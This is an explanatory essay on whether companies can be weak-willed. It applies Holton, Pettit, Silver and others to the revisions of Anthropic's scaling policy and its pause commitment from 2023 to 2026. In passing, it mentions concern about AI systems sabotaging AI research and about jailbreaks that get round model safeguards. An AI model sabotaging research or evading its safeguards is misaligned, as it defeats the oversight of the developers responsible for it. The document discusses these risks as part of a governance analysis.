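# Organizational weakness of will and the credibility of AI developers' safety commitments

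## Weakness of will, group agents and commitment devices

Weakness of will is an agent's avoidable failure to act on its own judgment or to keep its own resolution. Philosophers have discussed it since Plato, almost always in individual people, such as someone who decides to stop smoking, could stop, and smokes anyway. More recently, some philosophers have asked whether an organization can be weak-willed too. The question now matters in practice because companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly promised what they will do if their systems become dangerous, and some have later rewritten those promises.

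In a typical case, a company announces that it will stop training its models, or delay their release, if they reach a certain level of dangerous capability before adequate safeguards are ready. Some time later the models approach that level, the safeguards are not ready, and competitors show no sign of stopping. The company then changes the rule so that it no longer has to stop, much as Anthropic removed its own pause commitment in 2026. The new rule permits what the company is doing, but the company has not done what it told the public it would do. Whether this is a failure, and of what kind, depends on distinctions that philosophers first drew for individuals.

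### Akrasia and over-ready revision

The traditional account equates weakness of will with *akrasia*, a Greek term for lack of self-control. An agent is akratic when it acts, freely and intentionally, against what it currently judges best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* calls this the agent's "better judgment", meaning a judgment about which option is better overall, not a wiser judgment. Many philosophers have found such action puzzling, and Plato's Socrates denied that it ever happens. In *Corporate Weakness of Will*, Silver (2024) reconstructs Socrates as explaining apparent cases by a kind of illusion in which a nearby pleasure looks larger than it is. The agent changes their mind about what is best and then acts on the new opinion.

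In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), the philosopher Richard Holton argues that the tradition is wrong to equate weakness of will with akrasia, or acting against one's own judgment. He imagines a man who accepts every argument for giving up meat but goes on eating it. The man is akratic, and if he has repeatedly vowed to stop and given in each time, we would surely also call him weak-willed. Holton thinks we would not if the man cheerfully admitted to being inconsistent and had never intended to stop, however odd or blameworthy we found him.

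The man who never meant to stop has no resolution to abandon. A resolution, in this sense, is an intention meant to hold firm against desires that the agent expects to have later. For instance, I may decide now to work this evening because I know that other things will look more attractive by then. Someone who drops an ordinary plan, such as a choice of restaurant, is at worst fickle, but it is a more serious fault to drop a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat. Holton, in the *Bibliography* on his website, describes this fault as "over-ready revision". The revision counts as this fault only if it is also unreasonable, since clinging to a resolution can be mere stubbornness.

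A person can also revise a resolution too readily without being akratic. Suppose the meat-eater has resolved to stop eating meat, but in a restaurant the arguments against it seem less convincing. He concludes that he had been too strict and orders the steak. He is not akratic, since he is doing what he judges best at that moment, but he has given up his resolution because of the appetite it was meant to withstand. Holton regards this pattern as typical and holds that temptation tends to shift people's judgments, as well as their desires, toward the tempting option.

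A company that keeps its stopping rule but trains a model in breach of it may be akratic. If it first amends the rule for reasons it accepts at the time, it is acting in line with its current judgment, and any weakness lies in how readily it amended the rule.

Philosophers have disagreed about which of these failures to call "weakness of will". Holton originally reserved the term for revising a resolution too readily. Alfred Mele replied, using surveys, that the ordinary notion covers acting against one's judgment of what is best as well as acting against one's plan. Holton and May (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, ran further experiments and concluded that neither position was quite right. People seem to apply the phrase to a cluster of features that includes akrasia and broken resolutions, but neither is sufficient on its own, and the moral character of the action also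 matters. It therefore seems sensible to use "weakness of will" as an umbrella term for both failures, but with some caution, since observers may describe the same corporate decision differently depending on whether they approve of it.

### Group agents

In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares a person who lacks self-control to a city that passes sound decrees and "has good laws, but makes no use of them". A wicked person is like a city that applies its laws, but whose laws are wicked. Aristotle considers the weak person only half wicked, because his choices are good even though he fails to stand by them. He does not discuss a city that repeals a good law shortly before the law would bind it, which is closer to what a developer does when it rewrites a safety rule.

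Aristotle used the city to explain the person, whereas Silver asks whether a company can itself be literally weak-willed, perhaps even when none of its employees are. This question presupposes that a company is an agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) is a central defense of that idea. On their view, a group agent is an organization that forms judgments and aims, and acts on them, in a way that does not reduce to its members' separate attitudes.

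According to List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to pursue the latter in light of the former. It does not need to be conscious. List argues that we are provisionally justified in treating an organization as an agent if we cannot explain its behavior well without doing so, as when economists model a firm as a single decision-maker. Acting together is not enough to make a group an agent. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child, but nothing about their organization settles what they would do in a different emergency. A corporation has procedures for deciding what to do in new situations, and those procedures survive changes of personnel.

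Pettit uses an example to argue that a company's judgment can differ from the judgments of the people who run it, so that "the board believes" need not mean "most directors believe". Three people, A, B and C, vote on a claim *p*, a claim *q*, and the combined claim that both are true. Pettit leaves the claims abstract, but the three could be directors of an AI company whose rule requires it to stop if a model has reached a dangerous level (*p*) and the safeguards are inadequate (*q*).

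| | Dangerous level reached? (*p*) | Safeguards inadequate? (*q*) | Both, so the company must stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but by majority vote the board accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, and no agent can sensibly act on such a set of views. Pettit suggests that the group check each vote against its earlier ones and, where they conflict, discuss which to give up. If the directors let their votes on *p* and *q* stand, the board judges that the company must stop, although two of the three directors think otherwise. With three premises, and each director rejecting a different one, the board could in the same way reach a conclusion that no director believes. The company's view still depends on what its members think, but it cannot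 be determined by counting how many of them hold it.

This means a company can decide one thing while its people are inclined to do another. Pettit argues in *Akrasia, collective and individual* that some groups can be akratic as a result. Other philosophers reject this approach. As Silver notes, they hold that when we blame a company we are really blaming some of its employees, even if we do not know which ones.

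Group agents can also make promises, which Pettit distinguishes from reports of intention. A person who reports an intention and then fails to act on it can say either that they misread their own mind or that they have since changed it. A company cannot claim to have misread its own mind, because its authorized statements determine its intentions. If it *pledges* to act, it also gives up the excuse of having changed its mind, so that others will rely on it with more confidence. Pettit allows that a pledge may be conditional on what others do, and he limits pledges to intentions. No group can pledge to keep believing something, since new evidence may count against it. A developer's promise to stop training involves an intention, but that intention rests on beliefs about how dangerous the models are and what stopping would achieve, and those beliefs can change.

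### Commitment devices

Resolutions can fail even when an agent's long-term preference is clear. Holton describes a smoker who wants to quit soon but, just before each cigarette, would rather smoke it. One more cigarette does little harm and is compatible with quitting next week, so the smoker can follow the stronger desire every time and never quit. An AI developer may face similar choices. It can want a stopping rule to hold in general and still find, for each model, that one more release seems fairly harmless compared with falling behind.

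One remedy is a commitment device, an arrangement made now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive, so that an agent keeps to a plan despite temptation. The classic example is Ulysses (Odysseus) and the Sirens. In Homer's *Odyssey* (trans. A. T. Murray, 1919), Circe warns him that the Sirens' song draws sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to add more ropes if he begs for release. When he hears the song he does beg, and two of the crew tie him tighter. The plan relies on a crew who cannot hear the song and have been told to ignore his later orders, rather than on his willpower.

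Most commitment devices leave people able to break the commitment. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson 2009), a review of the economics literature, places these devices on a spectrum from hard to soft. A hard commitment carries a real penalty for failure or reward for success, such as a savings account whose holder forfeits interest after missing a monthly payment. A soft commitment has mainly psychological consequences, as with a separate savings account labeled "Hawaiian Vacation". The review excludes arrangements with a strategic purpose toward other people. A broader definition is more useful here because developers may publish safety policies partly to reassure customers or regulators, and the review's definition would rule out many of these policies.

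Binding oneself is not always wise, either. Bryan and colleagues give the example of Rachel, who is about to start a ten-mile training session and signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks instead of running. She thinks now that running is worth the effort, but expects to think the opposite once she is on the road. The contract will make her run only if, at that point, the cost of running seems to exceed the benefit by less than $1,000. Otherwise she will walk and lose the money as well. Even a penalty large enough to work leaves her worse off if her original estimate was wrong, and it may well have been, since a person in the middle of a run has better information about how much it hurts. Her choices alone do not reveal which estimate was right. The same difficulty arises for a developer that wrote its stopping rule years before it had any models to which the rule applied.

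In AI, scaling policies and mission-protecting structures are the arrangements most likely to serve as commitment devices. A scaling policy is a developer's published framework that sets out which safeguards dangerous model capabilities require. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Such a policy may contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or delay deployment when the required safeguards are not ready. A mission-protecting structure is a legal or board arrangement intended to keep investors or managers from overriding a company's stated purpose, such as giving a nonprofit or a trust the power to appoint some of the company's directors.

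### Three accounts of a changed rule

There are three competing accounts of why the company rewrote its stopping rule. One is that the company was weak-willed. On this account, it sincerely resolved to stop and could have kept that resolution, but gave in to the commercial pressure the resolution was meant to withstand. If so, its next promise is probably sincere too, but sincerity was not enough before. Outsiders should rely on the new promise only to the extent that something besides good intentions holds the company to it.

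A less charitable account is that the company was never sincere and published the rule to appear cautious, without any settled intention of stopping. Its next promise would then be very poor evidence of what it will do. A commitment device it designed itself would not help much, since an insincere company has every reason to choose one it can escape. Outsiders would have to judge the company by its conduct or rely on enforcement by someone else.

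Another possibility is that the company meant what it said, learned something that undermined the case for the rule, and reasonably revised it. Outsiders could then trust its next promise for as long as the reasons behind it hold, so they need to know those reasons. But on Pettit's account of pledging, if the company offered its original rule as a pledge, people who relied on it can accept that the revision was sensible and still object that the company had given up the right to change the rule.

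## Anthropic's pause commitment and its removal, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Until February 2026, every version included a general promise to stop if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. In later versions, the company promises to delay only in certain competitive situations.

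### The original commitment

Anthropic built the policy from conditional commitments. If a model reached a given level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. Each set of safeguards corresponded to an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

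Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deploying new models whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the corresponding ASL. The second version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), summarized this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, also describes a promise to pause both development and deployment. Including training is important because a model can be dangerous before any customer uses it if someone can steal it.

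The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in response to competitors' behavior only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, where AI would help with the defense. Even then, Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

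Anthropic's board of directors could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with the power to appoint some of the directors. The company had to publish any change before acting on it, but nobody outside the company could veto it.

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

In version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024, Anthropic kept the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards but loosened many of the rules around it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes. Under the first version, a model able to replicate and adapt autonomously would automatically have required higher safety standards. Anthropic made this threshold a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought that such capabilities, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3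 safeguards. It also allowed six months' worth of improvements to a trained model, instead of three, before a new comprehensive assessment was due. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing.

Some changes made the policy broader. Anthropic added a threshold for AI systems that could significantly advance AI development itself. It also replaced its fixed list of tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

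The change most relevant to pausing was a wider escape clause, in section 7.1.7. It applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, reasoning that its models would add little to the existing danger. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 exception was meant for something like a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, but an ordinary commercial rival could now be enough.

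Version 2.1 followed on March 31, 2025, and split Anthropic's AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The company also dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below. It considered this rule needlessly complex because dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

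Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14, 2025, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time later that month. The policy repeats word for word the earlier commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, but it changes a footnote on how secure ASL-3 had to be. The standard already did not require protection against theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. Version 2.2 extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic could meet the standard without being able to stop them.

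The company called this a minor revision and gave separate reasons for each kind of danger. For chemical and biological weapons, its main worry at this level was that large numbers of people might gain access to an unguarded model. This was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. For AI research, it was mostly concerned about sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which does not require stolen weights. The revision left the wording of the pause commitment unchanged but lowered the standard Anthropic had to meet to avoid a pause.

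### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

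Two weeks later, on February 24, version 3.0 took effect. Anthropic called it a comprehensive rewrite, and it removed the general promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It described the previous policy as a commitment to keep its own risks acceptable whatever other developers did, without mentioning the escape clause of 2024.

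Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement: evaluations were too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had passed a threshold, governments had been slow to act on safety, and it doubted that any company could on its own meet the requirements for the most capable models. It cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused the company of breaking promises on which many people had relied. Defenders of the change argue that binding commitments can force a company into measures that turn out to be bad for safety.

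The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The plans and recommendations differ most for AI systems that can automate or dramatically accelerate research. For these systems, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to argue strongly that nobody, including groups backed by the most powerful states, could use or steal their models in a way that makes catastrophic harm significantly more likely. This recommendation now includes protection against state-level theft of model weights, which earlier versions of the policy had required for sufficiently advanced models. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep central records of its critical development work and use AI to search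 them for threats. It also plans to test Claude's alignment systematically and improve its search for jailbreaks.

In version 3.0, Anthropic also merged its two AI research thresholds into one, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Automating an entry-level researcher's work no longer triggers anything by itself.

Anthropic committed to maintaining or improving its existing ASL-3 protections, including the classifiers that block dangerous content, the controls on which trusted users may bypass them, and its security measures. It reserved the right to change the details as long as the protections remained at least as robust. It also kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and its channels for staff to report violations.

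There were three main additions:

- **Risk Reports**, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, explain how dangerous it believes its models to be and whether their benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve them. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report too.
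- **The Frontier Safety Roadmap** sets public goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic describes these as a forcing function, a way to make the company do work that it would otherwise put off, but not as "hard commitments". It can change them, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it has failed to reach it.
- **External review** of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. No model met the first of these conditions when the policy took effect.

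The Roadmap has produced some results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to find jailbreaks with an internal method at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. It completed the work in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal covered only the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons.

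### When Anthropic still promises to delay

The remainder of the pause commitment is in Appendix A, which covers competitors. The appendix contains two promises to delay, both concerning "highly capable" models, meaning models that have passed the automated research threshold.

The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will develop one soon. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

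The other promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then delay until, as far as it can tell, it matches or exceeds those competitors' overall level of protection. Under a third provision, if a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

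Neither promise to delay applies if even one competitor is close behind and cannot show that its models are safe. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, and it is also when commercial pressure to continue is likely to be strongest. The promises may also fail to apply because Anthropic knows too little about its competitors. It expects to lack the necessary information in many cases, and says it will then use its best judgment. A model counts as highly capable only because of what it can do for research, so one that was dangerous solely because it could help make biological weapons would not trigger either promise.

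Version 2.0 also took competitors into account, but it required Anthropic to stop unless a competitor's conduct excused it. Version 3.0 reversed that default, so Anthropic may continue unless its competitors are either far behind or demonstrably safe.

| Version | What triggers a pause or delay | What excuses Anthropic | Who can amend the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Models outpace the safeguards for their ASL | An "extreme emergency", such as reckless scaling by a rogue state | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
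| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | A model passes a capability threshold without the required safeguards | Another developer passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | The board, in consultation with the Trust, on a proposal from the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A highly capable model lacks strong enough safeguards, and competitors are either far behind or all demonstrably safe | Losing the lead, or having a close competitor that cannot show its models are safe | As in 2.0 |
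| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.0, with a new definition of "highly capable" | As in 3.0 | As in 2.0 |

Anthropic's power to amend its policy has hardly changed since 2023. Under version 3.0, it must publish a revised policy by the day the revision takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice that a commitment will be removed.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

The two promises to delay have the same wording in version 3.4 as in version 3.0. In version 3.1, on April 2, 2026, Anthropic added a passage before them to make clear that the appendix does not prevent it from pausing in other circumstances. In its current form, the passage also states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that the appendix does not cover. Anthropic described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause whenever it thought fit. The passage expresses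 a willingness to pause but does not specify any circumstances in which the company would have to do so.

The more consequential changes were to the automated research threshold, because it determines which models count as highly capable. Readers had pointed out that doubling the rate of progress could mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1 Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities, which is a more demanding test because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. In the current policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means a gain of roughly 81-fold in a single year.

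Anthropic revised the threshold again in version 3.4, on July 8. It decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but the overall rate stayed constant or fell because other sources of progress were drying up. In that case, Anthropic reasoned, there would be good reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems.

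Under the current definition, Anthropic would meet the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also meet the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Because an expected doubling is enough, the company can act on a forecast without waiting for evidence from a particular model.

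The other revisions mostly concerned oversight. In version 3.2, on April 29, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, on May 26, redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which now depends on whether a model can substitute for the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read the fully unredacted Risk Reports. Version 3.4 restricted them to a group of at least 200 employees, which Anthropic said was necessary to protect highly sensitive information. It also added a requirement that Anthropic disclose when it has removed material from the public version.

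### The threshold and the delay of November 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 estimated that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. But METR, which had seen a private version of the report, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

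On November 10, in a filing for its public share offering, Anthropic announced it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige the company to delay anything, because the promises in Appendix A also depend on the position of its competitors.

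Anthropic nevertheless announced a delay on November 30. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the next model would come out in January, six weeks late, and that more than 100 employees would move to safety work.

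In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He argued instead for slowing down, and called for legislation to limit the pace of development. He described Anthropic's steps so far as voluntary and hoped to formalize them over time. Version 3.4 was still current on December 2, when Anthropic last updated its policy page.

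## The view that a company can be weak-willed

Anthropic could have shown weakness of will by dropping its pause commitment only if companies can be weak-willed. Philosophers who deny that companies have minds think companies cannot be. Those who accept that companies can be agents have given the question little attention. Silver observes that they have argued mostly about whether companies can be responsible for wrongdoing, and much less about how companies come to do wrong. The view that companies can be weak-willed still has defenders, who disagree about where in an organization the weakness arises.

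### Honest members, akratic company

Pettit made an early case for this view in *Akrasia, collective and individual*. He counts an agent as akratic if, under normal conditions, it fails to respond as its judgments or intentions require. Conditions are not normal if, for instance, the agent has a blind spot or an ineradicable compulsion, or faces "mesmerising" intimidation or temptation from outside. The definition does not require guilt or inner struggle, so a group with judgments of its own can meet it.

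Many groups have no mind of their own. An opinion poll might find that the public wants lower taxes, higher defense spending and higher spending on everything else, even if each person's views are consistent. Pettit (2003) points out in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that this is no reason to criticize the public, though we might well criticize a political party that adopted all three positions. The party claims to be pursuing a purpose, and voters will laugh at it if its positions contradict each other.

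A party can end up in this position even if all its members reason well. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. It generalizes a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts, where a majority of judges can accept each condition for holding a defendant liable even though most of the judges vote against liability.

The three directors in the earlier example face this dilemma, which can develop over several meetings. In March, two of them find that the newest model has crossed the dangerous threshold, and in June a different pair finds that the safeguards are inadequate. Together these votes require a pause. But in September, one director opposes the pause because he considers the safeguards good enough, and another opposes it because he thinks the model is still below the threshold.

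To stay consistent, the members must either reopen one of the earlier votes or accept that those votes have settled the matter. Pettit allows that a group may occasionally go back on an old judgment, but thinks that nobody could take it seriously if it did so every time. A group with a purpose must therefore often make its later judgments fit its earlier ones, even if most of its members would now prefer something else.

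Suppose the board does this, so that the company's judgment is that it must pause. The company becomes akratic if it then fails to act on that judgment, and it can act only through people, some of whom disagree. Perhaps the director who considers the safeguards good enough is also the chief executive, and lets the training run continue while staff work on a plan for stopping it. The director who thinks the model is below the threshold sees no harm in this and does not object. Both are doing what they sincerely believe is best. Pettit holds that it is up to each person whether to act for the group or on their own priorities. According to Silver, Pettit also considers good motives as likely as bad ones to set members against the group. The company judged that it had to pause and was able to, but it carried on, although nobody in it was weak-willed.

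Pettit describes akrasia, or weakness of will, as a constitutional disorder in which an agent fails to achieve the unity it claims by presenting itself as an agent. A developer makes this kind of claim when it publishes a stopping rule in its own name.

The example assumes that the directors vote sincerely. A director who opposes the pause and sees it coming can easily prevent it. If the director who considers the safeguards good enough votes in March that the model is below the threshold, the threshold motion fails two to one and the rule never applies. The minutes would then show a company acting consistently on its own judgments. The more strictly a board is bound by its earlier votes, the more its members can gain by voting tactically.

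### Weakness without feelings

Silver agrees that companies can be weak-willed but argues for it differently. He collects philosophers' explanations of weak-willed action in individuals and asks whether any could be true of a company. His example of a weak-willed individual is Chip, who decides not to eat chocolate at a party, eats some anyway, and regrets it.

Silver's company is an imagined version of Volkswagen. It wants to make cars cheaply and does not care about the environment, but it knows that the law forbids selling cars that miss fuel efficiency standards. It therefore adopts a policy of meeting the standards, even though cheating on the tests would be easier. It then cheats anyway, and has to pay large fines, loses public trust and apologizes repeatedly. Silver thinks that this company understood perfectly well that it should obey the law but failed to act on that judgment. He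 does not choose between the possible explanations for this failure, most of which appear in the table below.

| Explanation | Chip | A company |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion | The chocolate looks so good up close that he decides eating it is best | Managers get a misleading picture of an opportunity and wrongly abandon a resolution |
| Corruption of the will | Temptation corrupts a special faculty of willing | Doubtful, though companies have other means of self-control that can fail |
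| Overwhelming desire | He judges it best to abstain, but his desire for chocolate is stronger | The company's desire for profit moves its staff to commit fraud |
| Insufficient desire | He judges it best to abstain but is not motivated enough to do so | The company's judgment that it should obey the law does not motivate its staff |
| Reconsidered resolution | He reopens a question that he had settled before the party | The company abandons its resolution to obey the law, perhaps without formally changing it |
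| Habit | He eats whatever chocolate is in front of him and forgets to watch himself | Old practices of cutting costs and tampering with tests continue despite the resolution |

Giving in to temptation usually feels like something, and most defenders of corporate responsibility deny that companies feel anything. Silver replies that most of these explanations depend little on the feeling. They depend mainly on the fact that Chip made a resolution and dropped it, or made a judgment and did not act on it. A tendency to give too much weight to short-term gains could have the same effect in an agent with no experiences. A company can also apologize afterward without feeling guilty.

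The remaining states are judgments, desires, intentions and resolutions. People who believe in corporate responsibility generally already attribute these to companies, often because they think a state counts as a judgment if it plays the right part in guiding behavior. Silver concludes that they should accept corporate weakness of will as well. He does not expect to persuade anyone who rejects corporate judgments.

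He also suggests a minimal version, on which a company is weak-willed if it has most reason to do something, is in a position to act on that reason, and does not. This seems too broad, because it would cover a developer that carelessly released a dangerous model without ever concluding that it should wait, which most people would call negligence rather than weakness of will.

The Volkswagen example is also limited, because Silver stipulates that the company had a policy of obeying the law. The stipulated case is enough to show that the idea of corporate weakness makes sense, but not to establish whether the real Volkswagen ever resolved to comply. Silver also grants that greed and weakness among individual managers may be the right explanation of what happened.

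### Decisions that do not reach the routines

Silver doubts that companies usually become weak-willed in the way Pettit describes. Pettit's dissenters take part in the group's decision, know what it requires, and act against it for reasons of their own. But many employees of a large company have no say in its decisions, may barely know what the board has resolved, and are just trying to do their jobs. Silver is also unsure whether the dissent Pettit describes makes a company weak-willed. A weak-willed agent favors some of its own reasons over better ones, whereas a company whose members follow their private convictions may just have failed to respond to its reasons.

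He adds that Pettit's definition is loose enough to include compulsive behavior. This seems unfair, since Pettit explicitly excludes ineradicable compulsions. The objection about dissenters is stronger, at least if the dissenter is a junior engineer. But a chief executive who lets a training run continue against the company's judgment is using authority the company granted, so it is harder to treat this as something that merely happened to the company.

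Silver's more typical case is a fictional company called Chairs 4 All, whose mission statement lists diversity in hiring and promotion among its highest priorities. Seven years after adopting the statement, the company has not improved on any measure, and an independent audit finds it less diverse than 90 percent of firms of its size or in its sector. Some of its hiring managers are probably biased, and they are to blame for that. But Silver thinks the company has also failed, because it made a commitment and never managed to enforce it.

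He suspects that most corporate weakness looks like this. At least some of a company's routines work like a person's habits and continue after the executives have decided on something new. Employees who follow an old routine are still acting for the company, and for the reasons that led it to set up the routine, so their conduct is easier to attribute to the company than that of someone pursuing a private agenda. The larger and more complex the organization, the harder it is for a decision at the top to reach everyone who needs to act differently.

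Silver thinks companies may be even more prone to weakness of will than individuals. His description of large organizations is plausible, but he gives no measurements to support the comparison, and it is hard to see how anyone would make them.

Silver thinks companies are less prone than people to one common form of weakness, rationalizing. Someone who gives up a resolution to run every day may conveniently decide that running is bad for the knees. Companies have no inner train of thought like this and no psychological need to appear rational to themselves. Silver does not expect the executives of Chairs 4 All to respond to the audit by announcing that the company had acted well and had merely forgotten to update its mission statement.

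However, an AI developer that rewrites its stopping rule does something rather like this. A company can rationalize through meetings, memos and a policy team, without an inner voice, and it has good reason to want to look consistent to its customers and regulators. The theory of routines is therefore a better fit for a developer that keeps its rule but fails to follow it than for one that changes the rule. If a developer that changes its rule is weak-willed, it is more likely to be so by revising the rule too readily, which Silver regards as possible in companies but less common than in people.

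### Other places where the link can break

In *Weakness of Political Will*, Hernandez Flowerman (2024) develops a broader account for governments and other political institutions. She distinguishes *a* will to do something, such as an intention to stand up, from *the* will, a general capacity to turn such attitudes into action. In a government, this capacity is the whole system by which it makes and carries out decisions. She argues that Pettit, in his work with List, locates the failure only between the group and its members, although the system can also fail internally. She adapts the philosopher Amelie Rorty's theory of individual weakness to identify four places where the system can fail, and illustrates each with US inaction on climate change.

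A group may have an aim but never commit to pursuing it. Hernandez Flowerman thinks this happens when a polarized Congress deadlocks, with each party offering reasons for proposals that exclude the other's. A group may also be committed to an aim but misjudge its options. People tend to think less of options they believe they cannot have, and she argues that something similar happened when limiting global warming to 1.5°C came to look politically impossible. Some proposals then had a target of 2°C or 3°C instead.

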